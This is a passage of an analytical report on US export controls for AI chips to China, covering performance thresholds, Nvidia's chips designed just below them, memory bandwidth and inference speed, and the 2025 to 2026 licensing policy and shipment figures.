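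A company could join two large dies. According to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips have about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, twice as much as the H100's generation. At a performance density just under 1.6, that much silicon could have a TPP of nearly 2,560. Doubling the silicon would increase speed by less than 7 percent.

### The old chips and the next three

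The A800 has the same TPP (4,992) and density (6.04) as the A100. The H800 computes about as fast as the H100, for which Goujon and Kleinhans give a TPP of 15,832 and a density of 19.45. Both chips have a TPP above 4,800, so paragraph a covers them regardless of density. Removing the link condition was enough to capture them, although officials told reporters that the new density threshold would do so.

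The density limits covered the step Nvidia might have tried next, which was to slow the A800 slightly. A 4 percent cut in speed would have lowered the chip's TPP to 4,799 and its density to 5.81, just low enough to escape paragraph a, but paragraph b would still have covered it. To escape both paragraphs with the same die, Nvidia would have had to cut the speed by more than half.

The restrictions on the fastest chips took effect on 23 October, more than three weeks before most of the rule. On 9 November, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia had samples of three replacements, the H20, L20 and L2, and would begin mass production within a month.

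Official specifications for these chips are hard to find. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer asked for a data sheet and was only told to contact the sales team. The published figures come mostly from resellers and the technology press, and they can be misleading. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia preparing a China-focused variant of its B200 Blackwell AI GPU* lists the H20 at 296 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs For Chinese Market* notes that the listed speeds assume the chip can skip zeros, which the rule tells exporters to disregard. Without that assumption, the speed is 148 trillion, and multiplying by 16 gives 2,368, the TPP that Tom's Hardware reports. Using the listed speed instead would give 4,736, which would put the chip in paragraph b.

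Viperatech's *Nvidia L20 Enterprise 48GB*, a reseller's listing, gives the L20's speed as 239 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 119.5 trillion at 16 bits. Both work out to a TPP of 1,912. FPSBench's *NVIDIA L20* gives the die area as 609 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 3.14. The figure usually quoted for the L2, a TPP of about 1,544, is less well documented than the other two.

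| Chip | TPP | Density | Outcome for a data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | about 19.4 | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Outside 3A090: TPP under 2,400 and density under 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | about 3.1 | Outside 3A090: density under 3.2 |
| L2 | about 1,544 | No limit applies | Outside 3A090: TPP under 1,600 |

Each of the new chips is within 4 percent of a different limit. The H20 is 1.3 percent below the TPP limit of 2,400, the L20 about 2 percent below the density limit of 3.2, and the L2 (if the usual figure is right) 3.5 percent below the TPP limit of 1,600. Such small margins on all three chips make it very likely that Nvidia designed them to fit the limits.

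With the H20, Nvidia reduced the chip's processing speed and kept a fast link, the reverse of its approach in 2022. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* gives the H20's NVLink bandwidth as 900 GB/s, compared with 400 GB/s for the A800. The H800 had also combined a fast chip with a slow link. Nvidia could give the H20 a fast link because BIS had stopped limiting link bandwidth when it restricted the earlier design.

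### A large die, mostly for show

At the H100's performance density, a chip with the H20's computing speed would need only about 122 square millimetres of silicon. Nvidia instead used the H100's die, which is nearly seven times as large, at about 814 square millimetres.

Dies this large are expensive to make. Manufacturers make dies on wafers, and a single defect can ruin the die it lands on, so a wafer of large dies loses a bigger share of them. In an example from Goujon and Kleinhans, a wafer holds 600 of Apple's A13 phone processors, each 98 square millimetres, and 20 random defects leave 580 good ones. A wafer of the same size holds 66 A100s, and 20 defects leave 46.

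By that arithmetic, a wafer would yield roughly 460 good dies of 122 square millimetres, about ten times as many as at the H20's size. The real difference is probably smaller, because Nvidia can use an imperfect die for the H20 if the faults are in parts it has switched off. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* that the H20 has 41 percent fewer cores than the top version of the H100. If all 66 H20-sized dies were usable, the ratio would fall to about seven.

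Switching off cores explains only part of the lost speed. The H20 keeps 59 percent of the cores but has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, so Nvidia must have limited each remaining core to about a quarter of its usual rate for AI arithmetic.

Each H20 used a die that could have become an H100. It also required CoWoS, a packaging process in short supply that joins a chip to its memory. Patel and colleagues had expected packaging capacity to catch up with demand late in the second quarter of 2024, but they abandoned that forecast once they learned of the H20. Nvidia was giving up scarce capacity to make a much slower product, which suggests that it valued the Chinese market highly. Mujtaba reports a price of around $12,000 per chip.

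However, using an existing die saved Nvidia the cost of designing a new one and allowed it to have samples ready in weeks. The density limit made each unit of computing in China much more expensive to produce, without making it expensive for a company that already had a large die to enter the market.

Unlike the old link condition, the 2023 limits also restrict the performance of later generations of chips. A newer chip cannot exceed the H20's TPP unless its area is much larger, and a denser manufacturing process only leaves more of the silicon idle. Tom's Hardware expected a Blackwell chip for China to need severe cuts in performance, a proportionately larger die, or both.

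### Seven chips for one

BIS set no limit on how many chips a customer could buy. It takes about 6.7 H20s to match the peak TPP of one H100 or H800, so matching the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model would take about 13,700 H20s. At $12,000 each, they would cost about $164 million. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips, enough for a cluster of that size. This comparison leaves out electricity, servers and the extra work of coordinating so many chips, all of which favour the faster chips. But a well-funded company could pay for these too, so the density limit made a large cluster more expensive without preventing such a company from building one.

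Kendler acknowledged the problem in her November briefing, which the trade newsletter WTTL published. The controls limited individual chips, she said, but developers could get the same capabilities by networking many of them. She asked companies to suggest technical ways to put a hard limit on the number of chips in a network.

A second gap is that no density limit applies to chips with a TPP below 1,600. A designer could divide the H100 into ten chips, each with a TPP of 1,583 and a die of about 81 square millimetres. All ten would be outside 3A090 as long as they were on separate circuit boards. They would waste no silicon, and because BIS no longer limited connection speeds, each could have as fast a connection as the designer could fit. This is the workaround that BIS said it wanted to prevent, with ten pieces instead of three. It would add cost, since the chip would need a new design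 and the buyer would need many more boards and cables. Lowering the 1,600 floor would force designers to use even smaller pieces, but it would also bring more ordinary electronics under the rule.

Density is also a weaker sign of a chip's age once designers have a reason to lower it. CSET describes it as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, because dense chips usually cost less to run. The H20's density of 2.9 is close to the 3.04 of Google's older TPUv3, but the H20 is a modern chip with parts disabled, which lowered its density without making the working parts less advanced. The rule also didn't cover memory bandwidth, and Patel and colleagues reported that one of the three new chips would run trained language models over 20 percent faster than the H100.

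### "The very next day"

Goujon and Kleinhans thought the October rule was a clear signal that chipmakers shouldn't "even bother" designing fast chips for China. BIS had covered the A800, the H800 and Intel's modified Gaudi2 within about a year of its first rule, and a company planning another such chip would have to expect the same. They added that AMD, which had been considering a Chinese version of its chips, now had to give up those plans. They published this on 6 November, three days before the news of the H20.

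Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had already promised to update the rules at least once a year. On 2 December, she warned a defence conference in California that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular "cut line" in a way that let China do AI, she would "control it the very next day". Martin (2023), in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, reports that she singled out Nvidia and also asked Congress for more money, comparing BIS's $200 million budget to the cost of a few fighter jets.

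Raimondo was in effect adding a standard to a rule, in Kaplow's sense. Companies could still use the published numbers to determine what they could sell at the time. But whether they could sell the same chip a month later depended on whether officials thought it was too useful for AI, and no number defined that, so a company that took her seriously would stay well below the limits.

The threat could deter a company by shortening the time it has to earn back its design costs. The firm in the first section earned $1,000 on each of 100,000 machines a year and spent $10 million designing a reduced version. If the regulator bans that version after a month, the firm sells only about 8,300 machines, and the design cost per machine rises from $100 to $1,200, more than the profit. But if the firm can make the reduced version by disabling parts of an existing product, at a cost of $1 million, the design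 cost is $120 per machine and the redesign can still be profitable. Raimondo's warning was therefore less likely to deter Nvidia, which did not need a new die, than a company that did.

The threat's effect also depended on whether companies believed it. BIS had shown with its August 2022 letter to Nvidia that it could move quickly, but more than eleven months passed between Nvidia's confirmation of the A800 and the rule that covered it. By then, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited in Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules with new GPUs*, Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China. Nvidia also went ahead with the H20 despite the warning, and Mujtaba reports that it began taking orders in February 2024.

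### The industry's reply

Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Uncertainty Is at ‘All Time High,’ Chip Industry Official Says* (2023) reports that Mary Thornton of the Semiconductor Industry Association told a BIS advisory committee in the second week of December that uncertainty about future controls had reached "an all-time high". She said that chip companies plan production several years ahead, so they needed to know much more about the government's medium-term and long-term intentions. She wanted BIS to at least publish new controls as proposals and take comments before making them binding. She also said that companies should not have to "interpret the spirit of the law", which is close to what Raimondo had just asked them to do.

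Thornton had a good point about the harm unpredictability does. She said that foreign customers were designing American chips out of their products because of the controls, and sometimes because of a rumour of new ones. Losing those sales hurts American companies without denying China anything.

BIS had answered the request for more notice in its October rule, saying that a six-month delay to the 2022 controls would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. The history of the A800 supports the agency, since early notice of the 2022 test had given Nvidia a head start on a chip to fit it. BIS could have explained its longer-term aims without revealing the next set of numbers, but companies would still have had to interpret the spirit of the law.

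Others worried that the controls would hurt research. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Export Compliance Daily that the October controls would cut American firms off from their most profitable sales, reducing the profits they spend on developing the next generation of chips. If that happened, the controls would erode the technological lead they were meant to protect.

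Nvidia's immediate loss was probably smaller than this suggests. Patel and colleagues' forecast implies that demand for its packaged AI chips would exceed supply well into 2024 even without Chinese orders for the H20, so Nvidia could sell much of the same capacity to other customers. Atkinson's argument is stronger over a longer period, once supply has caught up and Chinese buyers have found other suppliers. Thornton said this was already happening with chipmaking equipment, where Chinese manufacturers won nearly half of the machinery orders that Chinese chip factories put out to tender in the first half of 2023. Those orders came before the October 2023 rule, so at most they reflect the 2022 controls and the expectation of more, along with China's long-standing effort to replace foreign equipment.

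## Adding a missing measure: memory bandwidth and the H20

By the end of 2023, BIS had tried limiting how fast an AI chip computes, how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and how much computing it does per unit of area, but never its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads and writes its own attached memory. Nvidia's H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's computing speed but reads its memory faster, so it is better for some of the work of running a chatbot. In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20 because of its bandwidth. Nine months later it added a memory bandwidth limit to its regulations, but set the limit high enough that Nvidia could apply to sell China a much more powerful chip, the H200.

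### Reading the whole model for every word

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip multiplies numbers that represent the text by the model's parameters, which engineers also call weights. A large model's weights don't fit inside the processor, so the chip has to read them from memory, and then read them all again for the next token. This limits how fast it can answer a single user:

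tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the model

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, fills 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads memory at about 4,000 GB/s, so it can read the whole model 57 times a second and produce at most 57 tokens in that time. The H100, at 3,350 GB/s, can produce at most 48 tokens a second, and the A800, at about 2,000 GB/s, at most 29.

Nvidia had cut the H20's computing speed, which hardly matters here. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so each token requires about 140 billion operations. The H20 can do these in half a millisecond but needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights, so its arithmetic units are idle about 97 percent of the time.

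### When computing speed matters again

Few companies give a whole chip to one user. They usually put requests from many users into a batch, so that the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every request. The reading time stays the same while the arithmetic grows with the number of users. With 8-bit weights, the arithmetic starts to take longer than the reading when

users in the batch = operations per second / (2 × bytes read per second)

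The size of the model cancels out. Each second, the H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations and read 4 trillion bytes, so it reaches this point at 37 users. The A800 reaches it at about 156 and the H100 at about 295. The table gives the maximum total tokens per second that one chip could produce across all its users, with the same 70-billion-parameter model.

| Users in the batch | H20 | H100 | A800 |
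|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | 29 |
| 32 | 1,830 | 1,530 | 910 |
| 64 | 2,110 | 3,060 | 1,830 |
| 256 | 2,110 | 12,250 | 4,460 |

The H20 is faster than the H100 until the batch reaches about 44 users. Beyond 295 users, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast, which matches the ratio of the two chips' TPPs.

These figures leave out the record that a model keeps of each conversation. The chip also has to read this record for every token, and each user needs a separate one. Suppose the record of a long conversation is 2 gigabytes. An H100, with 80 gigabytes of memory, can hold the model and five such conversations, while an H20, with 96 gigabytes, can hold the model and 13. Neither chip could then hold a large enough batch for computing speed to matter, and the H20 would produce about two and a half times as many tokens in total as the H100. Operators can make room for more users by spreading the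 model over several chips, which narrows the gap.

The H20 is much worse at processing a prompt than at generating text. A model can process all the tokens in a prompt together, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the weights. A prompt of 10,000 tokens would take an H20 at least 4.7 seconds and an H100 about 0.7 seconds. Training also processes many tokens at once, so the H20 is a poor chip for training large models.

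TPP is therefore a good proxy for training speed but a poor one for the speed of generating text. This difference became more important after BIS wrote the 2023 rule, because from late 2024 developers released reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer and so spend much more of their time generating text. Like the 40-bit encryption limit, the TPP limit matched the danger less well over time, but here the cause was a change in how people used the chips.

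### The letter about the H20

Raimondo had promised to control redesigned chips "the very next day", but Nvidia had been taking orders for the H20 for more than a year when the government restricted it. On 9 April 2025, according to Nvidia's securities filing, officials told the company that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Officials said they were addressing the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer. In *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, Nellis and Freifeld link this concern to the H20's high-speed connections and report that the Commerce Department also restricted AMD's MI308.

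The letter restored the limit on interconnect bandwidth, which BIS had dropped in 2023, and added one on memory bandwidth, setting both at the H20's figures. On a literal reading, Nvidia could have reduced both slightly and kept selling the chip. But the letter also included the words "or combination thereof" without giving a formula, so a company could not be sure how much it had to reduce them. That uncertainty probably discouraged a quick redesign more than two exact numbers would have.

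Nvidia at first expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion, but Nvidia (2025) recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had agreed to buy. Its H20 sales that quarter were $4.6 billion, about a tenth of its revenue. However cheap the H20 was to develop, Nvidia still had to build up stock, and a sudden ban left much of that stock without buyers. A company planning another chip for the Chinese market would have to allow for the risk of a similar loss.

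### The government changes its mind

In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed course and signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15 percent or more but had not published a regulation requiring it.

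The payment raised money for the government without reducing what a Chinese buyer could do with an H20. The reversal also showed a drawback of controlling a chip by letter. BIS can act within days and without revealing a new limit in advance, but it can reverse itself just as quickly, and a control that officials can trade away in negotiations is a weaker warning to chip designers.

By then the Chinese government had also become an obstacle to sales. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. Nvidia denied the flaws existed, but officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

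### Two limits drawn around existing chips

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which combines the H100's processor with larger and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now decides applications for China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It still presumes that it will refuse a licence for a chip that reaches either limit.

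The rule names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The table compares them with three other Nvidia chips, using the manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

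The H200 is about a quarter below each limit. The MI325X is less than half a percent below the TPP limit, a smaller margin than any of the three chips Nvidia designed around the 2023 rule had. But AMD launched the MI325X in 2024, more than a year before BIS published the limit, so the close fit is evidence of how BIS chose the limit, not of how AMD designed the chip. An analyst who finds a product just under a threshold therefore needs to know whether the product or the threshold came first.

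Setting a limit to fit existing products makes it easy to see what the limit allows, but the number then reflects what companies happen to sell. BIS did not explain why a TPP of 21,000 was safe when 4,800 had been too much in 2023. The H200 has 6.7 times the computing speed of the H20 and 20 percent more memory bandwidth. The government had changed its view of which sales served American interests, not its assessment of how useful these chips were.

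### Why a chip made only for China no longer qualifies

The new limits seem to leave room for another redesign. Nvidia's B200 contains two large dies. A version with only one would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, both below the limits, and would compute faster than the H200.

Such a chip would be subject to a different condition, under which an exporter may send China no more than half as much of a product, measured by total TPP, as it has shipped to American customers since the product's launch. If a company made a chip only for China, it would have no American shipments and so could export none. The company could offer the chip in the United States too, but it would have to sell two there for each one it exported, and American customers can buy the full version instead.

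The Bureau of Industry and Security also says in its summary that the policy applies only to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. The regulation's text contains no such date, so it is mainly the 50 percent cap that excludes new designs. This cap may be the chip rules' most effective measure against sub-threshold products, because it removes the reason to build them and does not depend on a better-chosen threshold.

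To protect American supply, the exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, or take factory capacity away from chips of the same or a more advanced generation for users in the United States. These promises are harder to check than the cap, because a chip factory can use much of the same equipment for several products. An official would have to work out what the factory would have made without the Chinese order.

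An independent American laboratory must also test each shipment in the United States before export. The laboratory chooses a sample from each batch and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. It must have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. Testing doesn't prevent lawful redesign, but it makes passing off a faster chip as a slower one much harder. The exporter must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch.

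BIS's definition of memory bandwidth covers memory stacked beside the processor in the same package as well as separate memory chips. It excludes memory that the processor reaches through its links to other chips, as long as the exporter counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. The January rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, so a designer might move memory behind those links to avoid the memory limit. But exporters have to report the interconnect figure, and BIS judges each case individually, so it can refuse a licence if the figure looks suspicious, without having to amend the rule.

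Case-by-case review depends on officials having the time and freedom to refuse applications. BIS expected the policy to add about 100 applications a year. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If so, officials may have reviewed applications less thoroughly than the list of conditions suggests.

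### How many H200s reached China

The largest published figure is for chips approved for export. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the export control law to publish licensing data, as announced in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military.

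*Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026) puts the number of approved H200s at 579,868. To export them all within the 50 percent cap, Nvidia would need to have shipped about 1.16 million H200s to American customers.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

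Deliveries picked up that summer. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had each received about 10,000 H200s. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that most had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

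According to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each by November, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The mainland therefore probably had tens of thousands of H200s. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so by that definition the total was much higher.

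Nvidia's accounts fit the lower figure better. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 H200s. Even at $12,000, the reported price of the much weaker H20, 600,000 chips would have brought in $7.2 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

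Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

### The argument over selling to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's longtime chief executive, argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who use American chips write their software for those chips, which makes it hard to switch and leaves Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers. Their other main argument is that the sales help pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead. Opponents reply that Chinese AI developers are short of computing power, so every chip the United States sells them helps them catch up.

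The effect of selling an H200 to a Chinese company depends largely on what the company would do without it. If it would buy a Chinese chip instead, the sale takes business from a Chinese chipmaker but adds little more than the difference between the two chips to the country's computing power. If Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet demand, the company would have to go without, so the sale adds the H200's full capacity and takes no business from Chinese chipmakers, which sell everything they make anyway. A sale can't fully have both effects, but it could keep developers tied to Nvidia's software in either case.

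The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies still wanted American ones, although buyers who expect rationing may ask for more than they need. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia. Judging by its response, Beijing thought that large imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers, which supports the first half of Huang's argument. But the response also shows that Washington cannot create dependence just by allowing sales, because Beijing can limit them whenever they threaten its plans.

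Nvidia's accounts give little support to the claim about research money. The $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China was about 2 percent of the quarter's revenue of $115.8 billion, which had doubled in a year, according to Nvidia. The company was not short of money for research, as it paid shareholders $28.1 billion that quarter through dividends and share purchases, almost 12 times what it earned from those sales. Supporters of the sales can fairly reply that the potential market is much bigger, since 3.4 million chips would be worth about $41 billion even at $12,000 each. AMD, a much smaller company, may also need the income more. Chinese sales mattered more to Nvidia in early 2025, when the H20 alone brought in a tenth of its revenue.

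The opponents' claim about capacity is easier to quantify. A company with 10,000 H200s, which compute about as fast as DeepSeek's H800s, could repeat the DeepSeek-V3 training run in less than 12 days at the same efficiency, so the shipments that several companies had received by November were large enough to matter. The stored chips would provide nearly 300 times as much computing power as DeepSeek's cluster, but only if Beijing let them in and their owners had the electricity to run them.

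Refusing to sell H200s to China would limit its developers less if they could use better chips abroad. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the company may not sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the outlet that some of this work may have taken place in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US government issued rules to stop foreign data centres from using advanced American chips to serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that these rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. That is at least four times a year of licensed sales to China at the October quarter's rate. Chinese customers may therefore have been getting far more computing power from chips abroad than from those licensed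 for export.

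## Backing the number with notices, purpose tests and aggregation

Designers could make AI chips that fell just below each of BIS's limits. Between 2022 and 2026 the agency also used controls that depend less on a single chip's specifications. It asked exporters for notice of chips just below a limit, set looser limits for chips not meant for data centres, wrote to individual companies, and told chip factories to presume that certain chips were controlled. Since November 2026 it has also added up the chips that a data centre makes available to Chinese companies.

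### A notification band below the limit

The October 2023 rule created a category, paragraph b of 3A090, for data-centre chips weaker than those BIS presumes it will keep out of China. An exporter could ship one of these chips by notifying BIS at least 25 days ahead. BIS could then let the sale proceed or demand a licence application.

Officials learn from the notices about chips close to the limit before those chips leave the country. The exporter has to do some paperwork and wait less than a month, and BIS staff have to spend time reading the notices.

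But designers can aim for the lower edge of a band instead. Suppose a sales ban starts at 100 units of performance, exporters must notify BIS of sales from 80 units up, and the maker earns $1,000 on each machine. If BIS refuses 30 percent of the notified sales, the maker loses an average of $300 on each machine built at 99. If each unit of performance is worth $12 to buyers, cutting the machine to 79 costs the maker only $240, so the maker cuts it and officials receive no notice. If BIS refused only 10 percent, the average loss would be $100, and the maker would leave the machine at 99 and notify. A band therefore gives officials information only while they rarely use it to block sales.

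Nvidia's choices in 2023 fit the first case. The company built the H20 and L20 just below the levels at which notice was required, treating the bottom of the notice band as the real limit.

### Chips "designed or marketed" for data centres

Any performance limit low enough to restrict AI chips will also cover some gaming cards, because both do the same kind of arithmetic. In 2023, BIS addressed this by applying the lower limits in 3A090 only to chips "designed or marketed" for data centres. For other chips, the only limit is a TPP of 4,800, and even above it an exporter could use the notification procedure.

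| TPP | Chip designed or marketed for data centres | Any other chip |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | No control under 3A090 | No control under 3A090 |
| 1,600 to 4,799 | No control, notice or licence, depending on density | No control under 3A090 |
| 4,800 or more | Licence, with refusal presumed | Notice |

The word "or" makes the test harder to escape, since a chip designed for data centres stays controlled even if the maker advertises it to gamers. But the evidence is largely the maker's own engineering decisions and brochures. Nvidia already had commercial reasons to keep the gaming and data-centre markets apart. Since 2017 the licence for its gaming-card software has forbidden most use in data centres, which pushes businesses towards more expensive products.

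Nvidia's best gaming card of 2023, the RTX 4090, exceeded the TPP limit of 4,800. Nvidia rates it at 1,321 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, but that figure assumes the chip can skip zeros, so only half of it counts. Multiplying that half by 8 bits gives a TPP of about 5,280. In December 2023 Nvidia launched a version for China, the RTX 4090D, with 11 percent fewer cores. Its rating of 1,177 trillion gives a TPP of about 4,710, or 1.9 percent below the limit. Gamers often run cards faster than their rated speed, and a 2 percent increase would bring this one back to the limit.

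The 4090D uses the same die design as the L20, the data-centre chip that Nvidia built to meet the density limit. Nvidia reduced the L20's TPP to 1,912 so that it could sell the chip to Chinese data centres without giving notice. It could sell the same die to Chinese gamers with almost two and a half times that TPP. The 4090D's performance density is about 7.7, so as a data-centre chip it would have needed a licence, and BIS reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial.

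The distinction has a technical basis. The 4090D has no NVLink connection and only 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 96 for the H20, so it is a poor choice for training a large model. But buyers can ignore how a card is labeled. Wccftech reported in November 2023 that Chinese workshops were taking RTX 4090s apart and moving the processors to boards that fit more easily into servers.

### The RTX Pro 5500

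In September 2026 Nvidia released the RTX Pro 5500, which tested the distinction on a much larger scale. The card is for workstations, powerful desktop computers used for work such as engineering and film editing. By late September, China's industry ministry was asking ByteDance, Alibaba and other technology companies how many they planned to buy, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026).

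Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* calls the card fully compliant with US export limits. This implies a TPP below 4,800, the limit for workstation cards that Nvidia can sell without notice or a licence. At 16 bits, that is fewer than 300 trillion operations a second, so the card could be up to twice as fast as the H20 and still be legal. If BIS decided that Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centres, a TPP of 2,400 or more would subject it to export controls unless its die exceeded 1,500 square millimetres, far larger than any single die Nvidia makes.

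The reported orders grew quickly. Tom's Hardware gives the first figure, from Reuters, and Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, adds how much of that amount Nvidia expected to deliver. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* covers a later Bloomberg report. The latest figures come from The Information, as reported in Korean by 정 (2026) in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*.

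| Date and original report | Chinese orders | Expected supply |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October, Reuters | More than 3 million cards, worth over $35 billion, from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | 5 to 10 percent of the orders |
| 4 November, Bloomberg | $70 billion, or about 6.4 million cards at $11,000 each | Tens of thousands of cards, roughly 1 percent, over the next few months |
| 2 December, The Information | More than 10 million cards | 6 million cards over one to two years |

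Some of this growth is probably padding, since orders more than tripled in six weeks while buyers were hearing that Nvidia could deliver very little. Even the first figure, 3 million cards, is hard to explain by desktop use because it is several times the three companies' combined workforce. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* gives a simpler reason, that the companies want the most powerful Nvidia product they can legally get.

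정 reports that ByteDance and other Chinese companies linked large numbers of the cards in early tests and found they could pre-train small AI models on them. Pre-training is the first and most computationally demanding stage of building a model. The cards have less memory than data-centre chips and handle data more slowly. Linking many of them also increases power use and running costs.

Matching the peak speed of the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for its V3 model would take about 6,700 cards with a TPP just under 4,800. They would cost about $74 million, less than half the price of enough H20s to match that speed. A lower TPP would mean buying more cards. The comparison also makes the cards look better than they are because it leaves out the link, which gave DeepSeek's engineers most of their trouble. The tests so far show only that clusters of these cards can train small models.

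The total supply matters more than any one cluster. Six million cards would match the peak speed of at most 1.8 million H200s, about three times as many as the Commerce Department had approved for China by May 2026. The tens of thousands of cards expected over the next few months would match no more than 20,000 or 30,000 H200s. The purpose test had left a way to obtain a very large amount of computing power, but by early December most of the cards had only been ordered.

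Nvidia blamed "outdated" curbs, according to Stan. BIS chose 4,800 to match a chip from 2020, so the limit is old, but that doesn't determine whether to raise or lower it. A supporter of tighter controls could also call it outdated because buyers now find uses for chips it doesn't restrict. Lowering it to 2,400 for every chip would stop sales of any faster card to data centres, and also to Chinese gamers and film editors.

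BIS could look at the buyer's purpose instead of the maker's, as it has done for supercomputers since October 2022. An exporter needs a licence to send a chip to China if it knows the buyer will use it in a supercomputer, even if the chip falls outside 3A090. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can do 100,000 trillion operations a second at 64 bits, or 200,000 trillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. If a card did 100 trillion operations a second at 32 bits, 2,000 of them within that volume would meet the definition. Published reports of linked cards make it harder for a seller to claim that it did not know about such a use. However, a buyer could avoid the definition by spreading the same 2,000 cards over a larger hall.

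### Letters to individual companies

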